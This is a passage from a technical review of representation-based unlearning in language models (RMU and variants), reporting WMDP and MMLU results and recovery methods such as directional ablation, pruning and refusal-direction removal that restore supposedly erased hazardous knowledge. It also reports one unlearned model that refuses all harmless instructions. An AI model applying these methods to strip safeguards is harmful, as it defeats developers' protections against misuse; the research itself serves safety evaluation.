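Dang, Hoang and colleagues tested a variant called Random Steering Vector (RSV). Its target is the original activation plus c·v, where v is a random unit vector from a Gaussian distribution. Chen and colleagues propose Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU). Its target is c·(p ⊙ w), where each entry of p is randomly +1 or −1, each entry of w is a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds c·k to the original activation, where k is a direction that represents a concept such as truthfulness.

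These are the scores for Zephyr, grouped by study because each group trained its own models. WMDP is the average of biology and cybersecurity.

| Study and method | Target on hazardous text | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSV study: original model | none | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| RSV study: RMU | c·u | 28.2 | 56.8 |
| RSV study: RSV | M_frozen(t) + c·v | 28.4 | 56.6 |
| SRMU study: original model | none | 54.7 | 58.5 |
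| SRMU study: RMU | c·u | 28.4 | 56.9 |
| SRMU study: SRMU | c·(p ⊙ w) | 27.2 | 57.1 |
| Concept study: original model | none | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Concept study: random vector | M_frozen(t) + c·v | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Concept study: truthfulness vector | M_frozen(t) + c·k | 28.2 | 54.9 |

RSV uses Gaussian vectors, which can point in any direction, and it does as well as RMU. RMU's success therefore doesn't depend on its narrow range of directions.

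RSV's target is the original activation plus a constant vector. If training hit this target exactly, no information would be lost at layer 7, because subtracting that vector would restore the original activation. Yet the WMDP score still falls almost to the level of guessing. A low score after this kind of training is therefore compatible with a model that has kept all its knowledge.

### Fixed matters more than random

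*Beyond forgetting* tests whether the random vector has to stay the same throughout training. With a fixed vector, Zephyr's WMDP score fell to 26.5%, and its activations on hazardous text had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with those of the original model. When Dang and colleagues drew a new vector at every update, training barely changed the model: the score was 53.1% and the cosine similarity 0.98.

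They explain that successive updates push in conflicting directions and undo each other. The loss makes this precise. Vectors drawn from all directions equally average to zero, so the average squared distance to the moving target is

‖M(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² + c²

The c² term is constant, which leaves the retain loss. On average, training with fresh random vectors therefore trains the model to process hazardous text exactly as it did before. (RMU's all-positive vectors wouldn't cancel like this, because their average is a vector of length 0.87. RMU might well still work if u were redrawn at every step.) Methods that push activations toward a whole noise distribution need a different kind of loss.

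So the model needs a constant push, whose direction can be chosen at random or, more deliberately, by using a concept vector. To find a concept vector, Dang and colleagues collect prompts that differ in the concept, train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and scale the classifier's weights to length 1. A random direction makes a fair comparison because, in 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has less than a three-in-a-billion chance of a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1 with any given concept vector.

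The two kinds of vector work about equally well for forgetting. On Mistral-7B, the truthfulness vector lowers the WMDP score to 25.0%, with MMLU at 53.0%, and the random vector lowers it to 25.5%, with MMLU at 53.6%. On Zephyr, the random vector does slightly better on both.

The unlearned models differ in other ways, though. On the single-answer format of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Zephyr's accuracy rises from 39.0% to 44.9% with the truthfulness vector and slips to 38.4% with the random one. A vector for positive sentiment cuts the share of negative film reviews that Zephyr labels as negative from 82.5% to 43.9%, compared with 77.1% for the random control. With a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B goes from refusing 3.8% of harmless instructions to refusing all of them.

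The added vector must be affecting prompts that the retain loss was supposed to protect, since film reviews and harmless instructions are not hazardous text. The Llama model that refuses everything still scores 62.5% on MMLU, only slightly below its 63.8% before unlearning, because a multiple-choice test gives it no way to refuse. A random vector may affect harmless prompts just as widely and go unnoticed, because it produces no recognizable behavior.

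Adding the vector isn't enough to make a model forget selectively. When Dang and colleagues added concept vectors on every prompt to the activations of a model that hadn't been trained to unlearn, its WMDP and MMLU scores either both stayed about the same or both fell. Training makes the forgetting selective by teaching the early MLPs when to add the vector. Dang and colleagues also did the opposite, training models to remove a direction from their activations. Removing a random direction had little effect in most runs (Zephyr still scored 50.2% on WMDP in one run, but 37.7% in another), presumably because activations contain very little of any random direction. The researchers accept that their methods may only mask knowledge.

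### Choosing which entries to push

SRMU is meant to aim the push more precisely. Its weights w are based on an entry-by-entry comparison of the average activations on forget and retain text, and are largest where an entry is much more active on the forget text. With Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU beats RMU by 1.2 points on WMDP and 0.2 on MMLU, which is about as much as the choice of questions could produce by chance.

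The weights seem to matter. Without them, WMDP falls to 25.0%, but MMLU also drops to 51.7%. The kind of randomness doesn't seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced the +1s and −1s with random numbers between 0 and 1, as in RMU, they got 27.6% on WMDP and 56.7% on MMLU, nearly the same as before.

In Chen and colleagues' ablation, setting every entry of p to +1 badly damaged the model, lowering MMLU to 28.8%, and setting every entry to −1 was worse still. They take this to show that the direction needs careful control. But a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1 worked fine, though it lies only about 30 degrees from the all +1 vector. Length alone can't explain the damage either, because a vector of mixed +1s and −1s is exactly as long as the all +1 vector and didn't cause the same damage. The cause may be a long push along the line on which the all +1 and all −1 vectors both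 lie. Testing this would require runs that vary length and direction separately.

SRMU's advantage is larger when the retain set comes from the same subject as the forget set, which is where RMU struggles:

| Method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

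SRMU is a real improvement in biology, where it removes about ten points more than RMU. It still compares poorly with training with Wikipedia, which leaves less hazardous knowledge and lowers MMLU scores less.

### Circuit breakers

A target vector may not be necessary at all. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted RMU's approach to interrupt a model as it begins to produce harmful output. They write that a random vector is "neither necessary nor optimal", and that its length needs extensive tuning. Their loss on harmful text is

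max(0, cos(M(t), M_frozen(t)))

which reaches zero as soon as the new activation is at right angles to the old one, wherever it points. A second loss keeps activations on harmless text where they were, as in RMU. They train LoRA adapters instead of the MLPs' output weights, and their training text consists of harmful replies instead of research papers.

Zou and colleagues measured how often a model complies with harmful requests, so their results aren't comparable with WMDP scores. Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. On tests of general ability, Llama's MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00, and MMLU scores were largely unchanged. They found that this loss balanced robustness and ability better than a random target did.

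It is also stricter in one respect, because bringing the cosine to zero requires training to cancel the part of the new activation that lies along the old one. Adding a vector at right angles to the original activation always leaves the cosine above zero, however long the added vector is. In the example with lengths 2 and 6.5, the cosine is 0.29.

Even so, the information can survive. For example, a model could split an activation's entries into pairs and replace each pair (x, y) with (−y, x). The result would always be at right angles to the original, so the loss would be zero, and the later layers probably couldn't use it. But anyone who knew about the change could reverse it and recover every number.

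## What sets the scrambling off

After RMU, Zephyr still writes normally about most subjects, which it could not do if every activation were scrambled (replaced with one near the target vector). Its three changed layers must therefore detect hazardous text and scramble the activations only there. The forget loss specifies the scrambling, but nothing in the training specifies how to detect hazardous text. The detector forms from whatever differences separate the forget set from Wikipedia.

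It is easy to write down the simplest change that would do both jobs. Suppose training adds the matrix c·u·dᵀ to one MLP's output weights, where d is a vector as long as the MLP's internal vector m. The MLP's output then changes by

(c·u·dᵀ)·m = (d·m)·c·u

The dot product d·m acts as the detector. When it is 1, the layer adds the whole target vector, and when it is 0, the layer adds nothing. Real training can change three layers freely, so its solution need not be this simple, but it must include something that works like d.

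The retain loss has a much larger weight, so it strongly trains the detector not to fire on Wikipedia text. But the papers in the forget set stay on their subject throughout, and Wikipedia articles rarely touch on it, so neither loss does much to determine how the detector responds to a hazardous word in a harmless passage.

### One word is enough

Before trying to recover any knowledge, Łucki and colleagues chatted with the unlearned Zephyr. It answered well on harmless subjects. Then they asked how to protect oneself from bacteria. The answer began with sensible advice about washing hands for 20 seconds, then recommended "hand sananitizer", and turned into nonsense a line later. The words "viruses" and "pathogens" had the same effect. The scrambling affected worried users as well as malicious ones, which is unsurprising because the forget set is defined by subject, whatever the user's purpose.

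Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which a mildly dangerous word in the question leads to an answer with more dangerous words, which add more noise. A simpler loop would also explain the scrambling, since each garbled word becomes part of the text the model has to continue, and garbled text is hard to continue sensibly.

Łucki and colleagues then examined the onset more closely by computing the cosine similarity between the layer-7 activations of every pair of tokens in one WMDP question prompt. The first 22 tokens had only moderately similar activations. Token 23 was "vir", the first piece of "virulence". From there on, all the tokens except a few chat-format tokens at the end had similarities above 0.8 with one another, and their activations were very different from those of the earlier tokens. The original Zephyr shows no such break. Łucki and colleagues compare the pattern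 to the Heaviside function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

Attention can explain how the scrambling spreads to later tokens. A word like "from" doesn't set it off alone, but when "from" follows "virulence", its activations carry information about that word. Attention in layers 6 and 7 can also copy what layer 5 has already added. Tokens before "vir" don't change, because a token can't attend to later ones. The forget loss encourages the spread because it also includes the ordinary tokens in a hazardous passage.

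At layers 20 and 31, the similarity between tokens had settled around 0.3 throughout the prompt. The scrambled activations may therefore still differ in ways that later layers can amplify, but attention to the intact tokens at the start of the prompt could also make them less similar.

The chat and the measurement are not quite consistent. If "bacteria" had caused a full jump, the answer should have been gibberish from its first word. Perhaps the detector's response is graded, as d·m would be, and "bacteria" scores lower than "virulence", but the evidence for this is only some informal chats and a single prompt. Łucki and colleagues also plotted activations for many WMDP questions and Wikipedia passages in two dimensions, and a straight line almost separates the two groups. That separation may partly reflect format rather than danger, since one group is quiz questions and the other is encyclopedia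 articles.

### Forget-set words as planted triggers

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* offers a more systematic test. Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears, then does what the attacker chose. In RMU, they argue, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, its words to the triggers, and the target vector to the attacker's chosen result. If so, a harmless question that happens to contain one of these words should set off the scrambling.

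To test this, they took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with a name for the COVID-19 virus, a frequent term in the forget set. The right answer stays in place, and the virus is an absurd answer to, for example, a question about what happens when something compresses the facial nerve, so the questions should become slightly easier. With the altered answers, the original Zephyr's score rises by 1.4 points, but the RMU-trained version's score falls by 9.5 points.

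| Model | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU with the inserted term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| RMU with noise | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Adaptive RMU with noise | 30.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| RSV with noise | 29.6 | 57.1 | 56.4 |

The RMU model still scores 22 points above guessing, so the trigger doesn't always prevent a correct answer. One likely reason is that the question comes before the inserted term, so its tokens reach the later layers intact and the model can still use them at the last token. In a WMDP question, by contrast, the hazardous words are often in the question itself.

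Other results fit a detector that responds by degrees. Dang and colleagues ranked two-word phrases from the forget set by how closely each matched the document it came from, and the closest matches did the most damage. Longer phrases also did more damage, with RMU's score falling from 52.7% with two-word phrases to 41.8% with sixteen-word ones. A sixteen-word phrase is a real piece of a hazardous paper, though, so it's debatable whether scrambling a question that contains one is a mistake. Raising c also lowered scores on the altered questions, presumably because a false alarm then adds a longer vector.

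Dang and colleagues ran the same test on six versions of preference optimization, which trains a model's outputs on forget text rather than its activations. All six did worse than RMU and its two variants, scoring between 24.9% and 43.2%.

They conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Their test supports the claim that forget-set words act as triggers, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is still there, because a model could lose all its knowledge of virology and still have its output scrambled by the name of a virus.

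### Adding noise during training

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called Random Noise Augmentation. During unlearning, they add a fresh Gaussian noise vector δ to the frozen copy's activations on retain text, so the retain loss becomes

(1/L) Σ ‖M(t) − (M_frozen(t) + δ)‖²

The idea is to blur the boundary between text that sets off the scrambling and text that doesn't, so that a single word no longer triggers it.

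With the inserted virus name, the noise recovers 5.0 of the 12.5 points that separate the RMU model from the original Zephyr. It helps Adaptive RMU and RSV more, and it reduces each method's forgetting on WMDP by one to two points. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, each recover a little over two points for RMU, so part of the gain may not be specific to this kind of noise. With the longer phrases, RMU scores slightly lower with noise than without it at every length.

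They also offer a theoretical guarantee. If a forget-set word disturbs each entry of the activation with variance η, and training adds noise with variance ν, then the chance that the noise-trained model shrugs off the word is about

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) ÷ (1 + g′/g) )

where g and g′ measure how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in the activation, without the word and with it. When η = ν and g′ = g, this comes to 35%. More noise raises the figure, but it can never pass 50%, which is not much of a guarantee. The derivation also treats the finished model's activations as random, whereas the noise exists only during training.

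It isn't obvious why the noise would help. δ averages to zero, like a random target vector redrawn at every update, so on average the same weights minimize the retain loss as before, and the noise only makes individual updates more erratic. That might keep training from producing an oversharp detector. It might also just weaken the unlearning, which would fit the slightly higher WMDP scores and the finding that noise-trained models relearn faster.

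### Damage to neighboring subjects

A detector that responds to vocabulary should reduce performance on subjects that share the vocabulary. This fits Li and colleagues' first tests of RMU, in which performance fell most in virology and computer security. Nearly every question on a virology exam mentions viruses, whether or not the answer could help anyone build a weapon.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for this kind of spillover inside the model. For each weight θᵢ and each collection of texts, they compute

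Fᵢ = average of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Fᵢ is large if a small change to that weight would matter for those texts. They compute it for every weight in the attention and MLP matrices, before and after unlearning, and express the difference as a percentage of the original. They do this for the forget set, for "adjacent" text from the same field that the model should keep, and for Wikipedia. The three percentages decide a model's class, with the rules applied from the top down:

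| Class | Rule | Methods in this class on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts are below 1.5% | RSV and two others |
| Globally destructive | The Wikipedia shift is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two | Gradient ascent and three others |
| Partially localized | The forget shift is larger than the adjacent shift | RMU |
| Collateral-dominant | The adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift | Adaptive RMU and three others |

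RMU is the only method in the best class, but by a narrow margin. Its shifts are 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on Wikipedia. The 1.01-point gap between the first two is smaller than the adjacent figure's margin of error, which is 1.2 points. Adaptive RMU is in a worse class because its shift is 0.2 points larger on adjacent text than on the forget set.

RMU also doesn't always fall into the same class. It was a no-op on Qwen3-32B but collateral-dominant on Zephyr, the model behind most of the evidence about RMU. Ataee and Triantafillou list a single value of c, 6.5, for all their RMU runs, which may make the target vector too short for a 32-billion-parameter model. They also trained adapters in every layer, whereas the original RMU trains the output weights of three MLPs.

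The shifts are also hard to interpret as damage. Across the twelve methods tested, the gap between the forget and adjacent shifts is almost uncorrelated (−0.13) with the corresponding gap in lost accuracy. A version of refusal training shifted most on adjacent text, by 17.8%, yet lost only 6.6% of its accuracy there.

Their simpler measurements are more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU removed 48.4% of the model's accuracy on WMDP and 27.9% of its accuracy on MMLU questions in virology, college biology and computer security. The methods that wrecked the whole model removed between 55% and 59% on both. So RMU removed most of the accuracy it could have on the hazardous questions and about half on the related ones.

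Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, follows the same pattern. RMU multiplied it by about 10,000 on the forget set and about 100 on adjacent text, and left it unchanged on Wikipedia. RMU clearly affected ordinary biology in this Llama model, although Li and colleagues' plot of activation lengths in Yi-34B had suggested it would not.

### If the detector fails

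If the knowledge is still in the weights and only the detector keeps the model from using it, then anything that disables the detector brings the answers back, even if it teaches the model no virology. In the simplest version above, the detector in each layer is one vector d of 14,336 numbers, in a model with seven billion weights. It can respond to thousands of different words and still depend on very little in the weights, so a small change there, even an accidental one, might disable it.

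This is only a hypothesis. The real detector may be spread over the three layers with plenty of redundancy, and disabling it wouldn't bring back whatever RMU overwrote in those layers. But if the hypothesis is right, a little training on text without the answers should restore them across the whole subject, which we wouldn't expect if RMU had really erased the knowledge.

Fine-tuning on a few ordinary biology papers should bring back the hazardous answers faster than fine-tuning on the same amount of Wikipedia. Fine-tuning changes whatever makes the model predict its training text badly. Harmless biology text triggers the detector often enough to ruin the model's predictions, and the quickest way to improve them is to weaken the detector. Wikipedia text doesn't trigger it, so training on that text should change the detector little.

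## What the model still knows once the added direction is removed

RMU's detector affects the model's answers only through the vector it adds. If adding that vector is all RMU does, removing it while the model runs should restore the answers, even if the detector keeps firing. This requires no training, so the model can't learn any virology in the process.

Researchers take the vector out with directional ablation. For an activation x and a direction r of length 1, the formula is

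x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

The dot product rᵀx gives the amount of x that lies along r, and the formula subtracts that amount. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied this to every activation in the residual stream to stop chat models from refusing requests, and showed that editing the weights so that no layer can write along r has the same effect.

Suppose that RMU turns a normal activation h into h + s·u. Ablation along u then gives

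x′ = h − u(uᵀh)

The repaired activation does not depend on s, the length of the added vector. It lacks only the part of h that already lay along u, which is one number out of 4,096. For example, if h and u had a cosine of 0.1, the repaired activation would have a cosine of 0.995 with h.

The forget loss is also lower when training erases the rest of the activation. If training had done this, ablation would recover nothing and the WMDP score would stay near chance. Ablation can't supply the answers, because r is the same 4,096 numbers for all 1,273 biology questions. Any recovered answer must come from the model's own weights.

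### Removing one direction

Researchers estimate the direction by running the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous prompts and averaging the difference between their activations. The first attempt on Zephyr, in July 2024, was an informal project that lasted a few days. The researchers estimated one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and removed both at once.

The gibberish mostly disappeared. The model now answered the earlier question about Thumb mode by describing a compressed instruction encoding for ARM microcontrollers, which is a sensible start. Its activations also returned most of the way to their original lengths and directions. But when the researchers asked a factual question about influenza, the model fluently answered that no such fact was known, whereas the original Zephyr had stated one.

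On WMDP, ablating the added direction recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. The researchers concluded that RMU works at two levels. They called the part that ablation undoes shallow and the rest deep.

The researchers suggested that the deep part comes from repurposed neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the MLP's internal vector m, together with the column of output weights that it multiplies. RMU's code changes only the output weights, so a neuron that used to write something useful in response to virology still responds to it, but now writes the added vector. Ablation can remove that vector without restoring what the neuron wrote before. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

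### A separate direction for every layer

Łucki and colleagues repeated the experiment but let the removed direction differ from layer to layer. They estimated the directions from questions that a language model had written about the papers in the forget set, without using the WMDP questions. The biology score rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 54.2% when a single direction was removed, and was slightly above the original Zephyr's 64.4%. The MMLU score went from 57.1% to 57.3%.

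They ran the same tests on two models they had trained on outputs instead of activations. For one, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of safety training, to make Zephyr prefer a refusal to the correct answer. For the other, they used negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the correct answer to a hazardous question less likely without training the model toward a preferred reply. Their version of NPO also trains the model to keep answering harmless questions.

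These are the biology scores, with recovered shares in brackets:

| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| One direction removed | 54.2% (70%) | – | – |
| A direction removed per layer | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Reading intermediate layers | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

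Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for the hazardous text but not for MMLU, then pruned them (set them to zero). This should damage hazardous knowledge in an ordinary model, but pruning 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its biology score by 24 points. Setting a weight to zero can't add a fact, so the knowledge behind that gain must have been in the remaining weights.

Pruning removes about 65 million weights, well under half of the 176 million that RMU retrained. It is also cruder than ablation, which may be why it recovers less. If it removes a repurposed neuron's output weights, it removes both the added vector and anything useful the neuron still contributed.

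In cybersecurity, the original Zephyr scored 42.6% and the RMU model 27.7%. Ablating the added direction at every layer raised the score to 41.6%, and pruning raised it to 41.8%, recovering 93% and 95% of the loss. By the earlier experiment's measure, more than half of this loss had counted as deep.

Adversarial prompts also recovered much of the biology knowledge, so the block can fail even when nobody touches the model's internals.

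### Whether any of the unlearning is deep

Full recovery in biology suggests that RMU removed little, if any, of Zephyr's biology knowledge from the weights. The standard error of the recovered share is about 4 percentage points, so a loss of a few percent could go unnoticed, but a loss of 29% could not. Most of the knowledge that removing one direction failed to recover was evidently still in the weights.

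A further experiment suggests why removing one direction wasn't enough. Łucki and colleagues still recovered all the knowledge when they removed directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU had changed. When they removed a direction only at layer 7, the score reached 56.7%, a recovered share of 78%. Layers 6 and 7 had already processed a scrambled activation from layer 5, so ablation at layer 7 removes the added vector but not the errors it caused in those layers. Removing a single direction would have a similar problem if the three layers don't all add vectors along the same line, since it would miss part of what each one adds.

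Full recovery also says something about the repurposed neurons. Take the simplest form of RMU's change, in which training adds c·u·dᵀ to a layer's output weights W, where d is the detector. Ablation along u turns the new weights into

W − u(uᵀW)

Both c and d have dropped out. Each neuron still writes everything it wrote before, except the part along u. So a neuron can start writing the added vector without losing its old contribution, and ablation then restores that contribution. The loss would be permanent only if training had replaced the old column instead of adding to it. The recovery suggests that training mostly added to it, which is also easier to learn.

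Ablation could fail even in a perfectly intact model, because it sets the component along r to zero, and later layers may rely on that component having its normal, nonzero value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that, for refusal directions, the altered activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful to the model. In one model tested there, ablation led to nonsense.

How well ablation works can also depend on details unrelated to the knowledge, such as the prompt format. Łucki and colleagues tried estimating a single direction differently, as the main axis along which the two models' activations vary. With questions in Zephyr's chat format, ablating this direction raised accuracy to 53.7%, recovering 69% of what unlearning had removed. Without the chat format, accuracy reached only 34.1%, a recovery of 12%. The unrecovered share for the same model was therefore 31% in one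 format and 88% in the other. This share is better read as an upper limit on how much RMU erased than as a measure of how deep the unlearning is, and a better attack can always lower it.

These results don't rule out that RMU destroyed some information. Some of what was lost from the three layers may have been duplicated elsewhere in the model, so losing it changed no answers. WMDP questions are also multiple choice, with four options, and a model could lose a precise detail and still pick it out of a list. That might explain the wrong answer about influenza, although that answer came from the version with only one direction removed per subject.

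### What the original model contributes

Łucki and colleagues needed the original Zephyr to estimate their directions, but those directions are very unlikely to have supplied the answers to more than a thousand WMDP questions. Although the directions for 32 layers contain 131,072 numbers in total, as many as a rank-16 adapter on one square matrix, no one fitted these numbers to any answers. Each direction is an average over many questions, none of them from WMDP, and ablation only removes information from the activations.

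They also estimated the directions using only the unlearned model, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions and harmless text. Ablating these directions raised the biology score to 52.5% when the harmless text came from Wikipedia and 54.6% when it came from MMLU questions, recovering 66% and 72% of the points lost to unlearning. In the same set of runs, ablating directions from the original model raised the score to 64.9%, recovering 101% of the lost points.

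The original model probably helps by giving a cleaner estimate of the added direction. When the same prompt is run through both models, any difference in their activations comes from RMU. When a virology question and a Wikipedia article are run through the RMU model alone, the difference includes both the added vector and whatever normally distinguishes virology from other subjects. Ablating it then removes some of the information the model needs to answer. The MMLU scores fit this explanation. They fell to 52.4% with Wikipedia and 53.7% with MMLU questions, but stayed at 56.8% with the original model.

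The results with the original model are therefore the right ones for judging whether the knowledge is still in the weights. The risk from a released model, however, depends on who has the original. Anyone can download Zephyr, but a developer could publish only the unlearned version of a model and keep the original private. Even then, Łucki and colleagues' results suggest that an outsider could recover about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

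### Whether NPO removes more than RMU

Ablation recovers only 45% of the lost biology accuracy from the NPO model. Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in the model's resistance to this and their other methods, but the ablation result is weak evidence of erasure. Ablation also recovers only 62% from the DPO model, which they trained merely to refuse. That kind of safety training isn't supposed to erase knowledge, so the DPO model probably still has nearly all of the knowledge that ablation failed to recover.

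Ablation also suits RMU unusually well, because RMU trains the model to add a fixed vector at a few early layers. NPO and DPO have no such target, and their effects are spread more widely through the model. Ablation at any single layer brought these two models to 38% at most. Ablating every layer of the NPO model lowered its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so the procedure damaged the model's general knowledge as it restored the hazardous knowledge. Directions estimated from Wikipedia worked better on NPO than directions from the original model, raising the biology score to 49.4% and recovering 57% of the loss. Fine-tuning on enough general biology papers restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

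The NPO model had also lost six points on MMLU before any recovery attempt, compared with one point for RMU, so some of what looks like deeper unlearning may be general damage to the model.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another way to investigate output-trained methods that includes restoring the original weights in parts of an unlearned model. This can help show where unlearning changed the model. But restoring the weights would also bring back any facts that unlearning had erased from them, so recovering knowledge this way is weaker evidence that it survived than recovering it by ablation.

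### Why the intermediate layers look empty

Łucki and colleagues' last method, the logit lens, converts the activation after each layer to logits as if it were the final one. In the original Zephyr, this recovers correct answers from layer 19 onward. In the RMU model, the best layer gives 31.8% accuracy, barely above the model's ordinary score. RMU removes the most knowledge of the three unlearning methods as measured by the logit lens, but the least as measured by ablation.

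Both results are correct. The logit lens and Li and colleagues' linear probes both read activations, and when the input to the later layers is scrambled, those layers don't retrieve the facts they store. Ablating the added direction gives them a usable input, and they produce the right answer with the same weights.

DPO shows the opposite pattern. The model still computes many of the answers in its intermediate layers and changes its output later. The answers are therefore easy to read from those layers, but ablation recovers fewer of them than in the RMU model.

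*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) explains that a linear probe gives a lower bound on the information in an activation if its accuracy beats a suitable baseline. When a probe fails, that doesn't set an upper bound, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't read.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, try to recover more of the remaining knowledge. They point out that a model can fail a multiple-choice question by ranking just a few tokens in the wrong order at one position. They train a small decoder at each layer to write out answers from the forget set, instead of a four-way classifier, and test it on held-out questions. In one example from a news benchmark, a model unlearned with NPO gives the wrong year for a party, 2004, while a decoder reading layer 28 gives the correct year, 2005. They report that substantial information survives in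 the activations across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, including WMDP, and that RMU's apparent robustness under linear probing can be misleading.

They also prove that a model's outputs can hide what its activations contain. Let V be the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and suppose that an answer is encoded by the activation's position along a direction v. If all the entries of V·v are equal, moving along v adds the same number to every logit and leaves every probability unchanged. More generally, under their assumptions,

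information visible in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

where ε measures how far the entries of V·v are from being equal, and μ is the average position along v for each answer. There is also a lower bound on the information in the activation itself, and that bound doesn't depend on V. Training can therefore bring ε to zero and silence the output while the activation still encodes the answer.

The theorem describes knowledge that reaches the last activation but not the output. RMU can disrupt the model's computation much earlier, before the model retrieves the knowledge. Even a perfect decoder might then find little in the scrambled activations, even if the weights still hold all of the knowledge.

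### Checks on other models

Two informal projects have since tried ablation on other models. They carry less weight than a full paper, but both include random directions as a control, which tests whether any disturbance to the model would recover a few answers.

duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, reports an undergraduate thesis project on Gemma-2-2B, a model a little over a third the size of Zephyr. The author estimated directions for biology and cybersecurity, and averaged them to get a shared one.

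| Gemma-2-2B | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| Shared direction removed | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| Biology direction removed | 50.4 | 29.5 | 47.3 |
| Cybersecurity direction removed | 48.4 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| Random direction removed | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |

The reported recovery from removing the shared direction is 74.2% in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. The scores in the table give about 75% and 66%. Removing a random direction at right angles to the shared one recovered nothing.

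RMU lowered this model's MMLU score by over six points, and ablation restored four of them. Much of the damage to general ability therefore also seems to come from the added vector, presumably because the detector fires on harmless questions.

The biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, which the author takes as a sign that the model uses one mechanism for both subjects. But RMU's two target vectors already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 before training, which could explain most of the similarity.

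When two directions have a cosine of 0.8, removing one still leaves 60% of the other's length. This may be why removing only the biology direction recovered just a third of the lost cybersecurity accuracy, while removing the cybersecurity direction recovered about 86%. These shares are rough because the total loss was only eight points, but they again show how much the unrecovered part depends on which direction researchers remove.

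duahaulaplanh calls the unrecovered quarter to a third deep unlearning and attributes it to diffuse changes in the weights, while acknowledging that the mechanism is unknown. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, offered one lead. In the RMU model, the features that contributed most to the added direction included one for words about infectious disease, as we would expect if the detector works by subject. Some biology features remained active after ablation. But removing the strongest of them as well raised the biology score by only 1.1 points, which could be chance.

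In the other project, a single researcher tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2026. The original model scores 73.2% in biology. Ablation raised the RMU version from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the lost accuracy, and raised a variant called ILU-RMU from 34.3% to 57.9%, recovering 61%. Among four output-trained models, NPO recovered 64% and IDK-AP 19%, while the other two showed no confirmed recovery. MMLU scores stayed about the same. NPO recovered slightly more than RMU here, the reverse of Łucki and colleagues' ranking, though this NPO model writes incoherent text whatever the prompt.

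The same researcher tested whether the block is just a form of refusal. In the ILU-RMU model, removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero, but the biology score didn't rise, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. At least in that model, refusal and unlearning use different directions, though ablation works against both.

The researcher also had the models explain their answers to a small sample of questions whose answers had changed after the recovery attempts. The explanation supported the correct answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, the model picked the right letter without supporting it, or contradicted itself. This makes the recovered scores look less impressive, but much of the confusion isn't specific to the recovered answers. The RMU model's explanations were also contradictory for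 37% of the questions it had answered correctly all along, compared with about 7% for the original Llama.

Lucky guesses account for some of the rest. If a model that scores 53.9% knows some answers and guesses at the others, it knows about 38% of them and guesses another 15% correctly, so more than a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. For the original Llama, which scores 73.2%, the share is only about an eighth.

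## How quickly fine-tuning and adapters restore the knowledge

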